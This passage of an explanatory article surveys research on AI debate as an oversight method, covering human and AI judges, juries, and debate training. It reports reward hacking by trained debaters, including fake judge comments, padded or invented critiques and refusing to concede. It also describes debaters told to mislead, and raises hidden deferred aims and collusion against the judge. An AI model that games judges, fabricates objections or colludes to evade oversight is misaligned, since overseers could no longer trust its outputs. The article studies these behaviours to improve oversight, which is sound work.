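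Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling them apart. The judges also checked less for themselves once a critic had spoken, and mostly summarised what it had told them.

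Five pairs are too few to establish this, especially since the two conditions always held or failed together. In a second account of their work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026, updated in June), the same researchers say that the judge must be above a certain level of ability for debate to help. That explanation also fits the programming results, where the judge that benefited could solve 65% of the problems alone and the two that didn't could solve 59% and 52%.

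The critic's first message accounted for the whole gain. In the pairs where debate helped, later rebuttals changed only 1% to 6% of verdicts. An overseer who only wants a better verdict on one answer could therefore ask for one independent critique and skip the rest of the debate.

### Can debate correct a judge's false belief?

A debate may have to change a view the judge already holds. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), which drew on 507 human judgments. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about and recruited judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

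For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed is likely to accept the false statement that American policy in the 1970s was about exploratory research, and to reject the true statement that it restricted an existing market. Each judge first chose between two statements of this kind. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated them in three rounds of up to 100 words per turn, with one copy assigned to defend the false statement. Afterwards the judge chose again.

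The debaters were copies of one model and had no private documents, so information was not divided between them. They did know more than the non-expert judges.

The procedure varied for some judges. One group read a debate but then answered a related question, such as whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Two other groups discussed the debate afterwards with other people or with AI models. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after the debate or consultancy, excluding any effect of the later discussions.

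| What judges did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate before discussing it with people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate before discussing it with AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The 16-point gain in the second row is statistically significant, but it probably overstates the effect. This group began well below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing between two options, so its accuracy would have risen to 50% if the debate had only made everyone give up their first answer and guess. The published percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give the final figure a margin of error of about ten points.

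The average accuracy of the three groups that answered the same question twice is more reliable, and it rose from about 48% to 58%. Accuracy rose in every group that read a debate, whereas consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate. So debate seems to help people with false beliefs, but they were still wrong about 40% of the time after reading one.

Judges' confidence gave some indication of which verdicts to trust. In the combined data from the main debate and the human discussion groups, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100. Only 27.6% of answers met that threshold. An overseer could accept these high-confidence verdicts and look for further evidence on the rest.

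### AI models as judges

Debate helped AI judges much less in the same study. The next table shows results for models that were not told what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

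Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B are statistically significant. Most of these judges probably knew the facts from their training, so the debaters had little to tell them, and a fluent case for the false statement could only mislead them. Claude Sonnet 4 fell about as much after a consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

Models were also instructed to hold a true or false belief about the topic. Among judges given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell after a debate from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. It is hard to say what this means for a model that is really mistaken, because the instructions told judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if they met strong enough reasons. A judge that didn't change its answer may just have been following the first instruction.

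Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and helps less when it has to overturn a belief the judge already holds. That would explain why AI judges gained so much from debates about stories hidden from them and so little here. In November 2026, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues tested debate on a more practical task, spotting sabotaged research, and found little or no benefit over a single AI judge (*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*).

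### Juries

Several judges might do better than one if they make different mistakes. When Carro and colleagues combined their human judges' answers into group votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest result for human judges in the study.

Talking to each other did not help the human judges further. Groups of two to four people read a debate and then discussed it for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it. Among people who discussed the debate with two AI models, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change well within the range of chance.

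Discussion could make AI juries less accurate. Each jury was a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with either one or two instructed to hold the false belief. When the panels had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In these panels, 53.8% of judges in the minority switched sides, compared with 5.1% of those in the majority.

Judges without a consensus rule also gave in to the majority, though less often. Judges in the minority abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time and the wrong one 17.7% of the time, even though those with the right answer were more confident. Debaters in group discussions also abandon correct minority answers in this way.

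In seven-member panels, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the members were different models, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% when they were identical copies. In the mixed panels, judges with the wrong answer were more likely to give in than judges with the right one. However, the members of these panels also had different invented personalities, so the mix of models may not fully explain the better results.

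Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly improve any type of AI panel. An overseer who wants a jury would probably do best to choose different models, collect their verdicts separately and count them.

### Training a model on the verdicts

Debating did not change the debaters in any of these experiments. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small open model on debates against itself about texts that the judge couldn't see. As before, the debaters knew more than the judge, but they both had the same information. The trained model beat its earlier version 82.5% of the time and quoted more evidence, and judges became more accurate. But explicit refutation did not yet seem to affect their verdicts, although the case for debate depends on it.

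In August 2026, a team at Google DeepMind trained a much stronger model and measured whether its own answers improved. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes training on difficult competition mathematics, with a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class in two roles and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Each debate went as follows:

1. Alice writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
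2. Bob reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is *r*, the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − *r*. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

One model plays both roles and learns from both, while the judge stays the same throughout. Alice, Bob and the judge all see the same problem with no hidden text, so information is not divided between them. The trained model's only advantage over the judge is greater capability, which it gained during training. It began slightly below the judge's level and soon overtook it.

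For comparison, the team also trained Alice without Bob, using the judge's votes on her solution alone, and trained her directly on the true answers. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the true answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between an imperfect judge and a perfect one:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

This percentage is rough. It comes from three training runs with the judge alone, four with debate and only one with the true answers, and a half-point difference in any of them would change it noticeably.

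More importantly, without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising after the peak while her accuracy fell. She had learned to exploit the judge by adding comments written as if by the judge or Bob. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

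When Bob took part, Alice did not develop these tricks, and her accuracy stayed near its peak. On mathematics problems, a developer training Alice alone could have checked her answers and stopped before her accuracy fell. That isn't possible on tasks where nobody knows the answers, so a method that holds its accuracy is much more useful than its two-point advantage at the peak suggests. The critic prevented a misaligned behaviour that training would otherwise have produced, which is a stronger result than correcting a single answer.

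The critic had to learn alongside Alice. In preliminary runs with a fixed critic, results were no better than with the judge alone, and sometimes worse.

### Why the critic needs a word limit

Debate training at first led Bob to exploit the judge. He wrote longer and longer critiques, and because the judge was biased towards length, he soon won on almost every problem. The Google DeepMind team's post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that accuracy then collapsed. Alice could no longer learn much, since she lost whether her solution was right or wrong.

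The post attributes Bob's advantage to the order of play. Bob can tailor his attack to Alice's solution after reading it, while Alice has to write a solution that will survive any attack. The team therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and reduced Bob's reward when he went over, but let him reason privately for as long as he liked. All three limits kept the game stable. However, a subtle mathematical error can take more than 150 words to explain, so the limits may also exclude some of the criticism the judge most needs.

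The limit did not make Bob honest either. In some runs he was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because conceding reduced his reward. He pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled over the wording of the problem and used bold type and capital letters to impress the judge.

The team accepts this because only Alice's first answer matters after training. It compares Bob to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. That comparison makes sense if the two roles stay separate, but the same model plays both, and each step that makes it more accurate as Alice comes with one that rewards it for misleading a judge as Bob. The experiment did not measure whether the habit of misleading spreads to other tasks.

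Another of the team's experiments suggests that the judge was part of the problem. The researchers rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether by defending Alice or refuting her. He improved slowly, although in a separate test he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones quite well. A critic that knows the truth may still find it easier to persuade the judge with an objection that merely sounds good.

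The DeepMind team contrasts its results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to propose and criticise solutions to easier mathematics problems. In both experiments, the judge was weaker than the debaters, and information was not divided between the debaters. The proposer became more accurate in both, but in the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to win with spurious objections and exploited the judge more as training went on.

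The two experiments differ in several ways, so it isn't clear why only one judge remained reliable. Wells and colleagues used a model that could already solve most of its problems before training, and they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. In both experiments, the agent that proposed answers improved while the agent that criticised them learned to mislead, so rising accuracy is not evidence that the debate is honest.

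### A weaker judge and a right of reply

A future overseer may be much weaker than the models it judges. The DeepMind team simulated this by switching off the judge's reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, which made the judge unlikely to solve the problems itself. With this judge and no critic, Alice's exploitation began sooner. Adding Bob helped, but he mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely accusing her of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him.

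Letting Alice reply to the critique brought her accuracy nearly to the level that debate had achieved with the normal judge. Alice also used capital letters and accusations in her replies, but the judge went back to paying attention to the mathematics. With the normal judge, the reply had made no difference.

This seems to conflict with Elasky and colleagues, who found that rebuttals did not help. But the critics in that study had not been trained to win, and they mostly erred by failing to object to wrong solutions. Rebuttals are more useful against a critic that has learned to make things up.

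### Debaters told to mislead

The DeepMind team also tested whether training could correct debaters that start out misaligned. The team instructed Alice to give a wrong final answer. In some runs with the weakened judge, it also instructed Bob to bring about the wrong verdict by defending Alice when she was wrong and attacking her when she was right.

Alice obeyed the instruction at first, sometimes so clumsily that she revealed the plan, as in "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training continued, she began to ignore it. Her accuracy rose to about the same peak as in runs without the instruction, and her solutions became indistinguishable from ordinary ones, so by the experiment's criteria, training had corrected Alice as well as her answers.

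Debate was only partly responsible for Alice's recovery. She also recovered when she trained without Bob, because right answers won more of the judge's votes than wrong ones did. As before, Bob's contribution with either judge was to keep her from exploiting the judge later.

Training did not correct Bob. When he had instructions to mislead the weakened judge, he kept inventing arithmetic errors and flaws in Alice's solutions, and the judge kept believing him. Whenever Alice is right, Bob's reward and his instructions both favour attacking her solution, so training gave him no incentive to stop. Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob, but the judge's verdicts were less reliable.

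The team calls this "a relatively mild stress test". Training can easily override an instruction in a prompt, since the model can already solve the problems and gets more reward for doing so. It has no aim of its own that depends on the wrong answer. A model that had acquired such an aim in earlier training might give right answers as long as they were rewarded, and keep the aim for later. The experiment gave Alice no reason to do this, and the team has not yet tested debate against misaligned behaviour that a model has learned.

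The reward also set Alice and Bob against each other from the start. According to the post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, models that were already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge instead. The team therefore wants to begin debate training before a model becomes misaligned.
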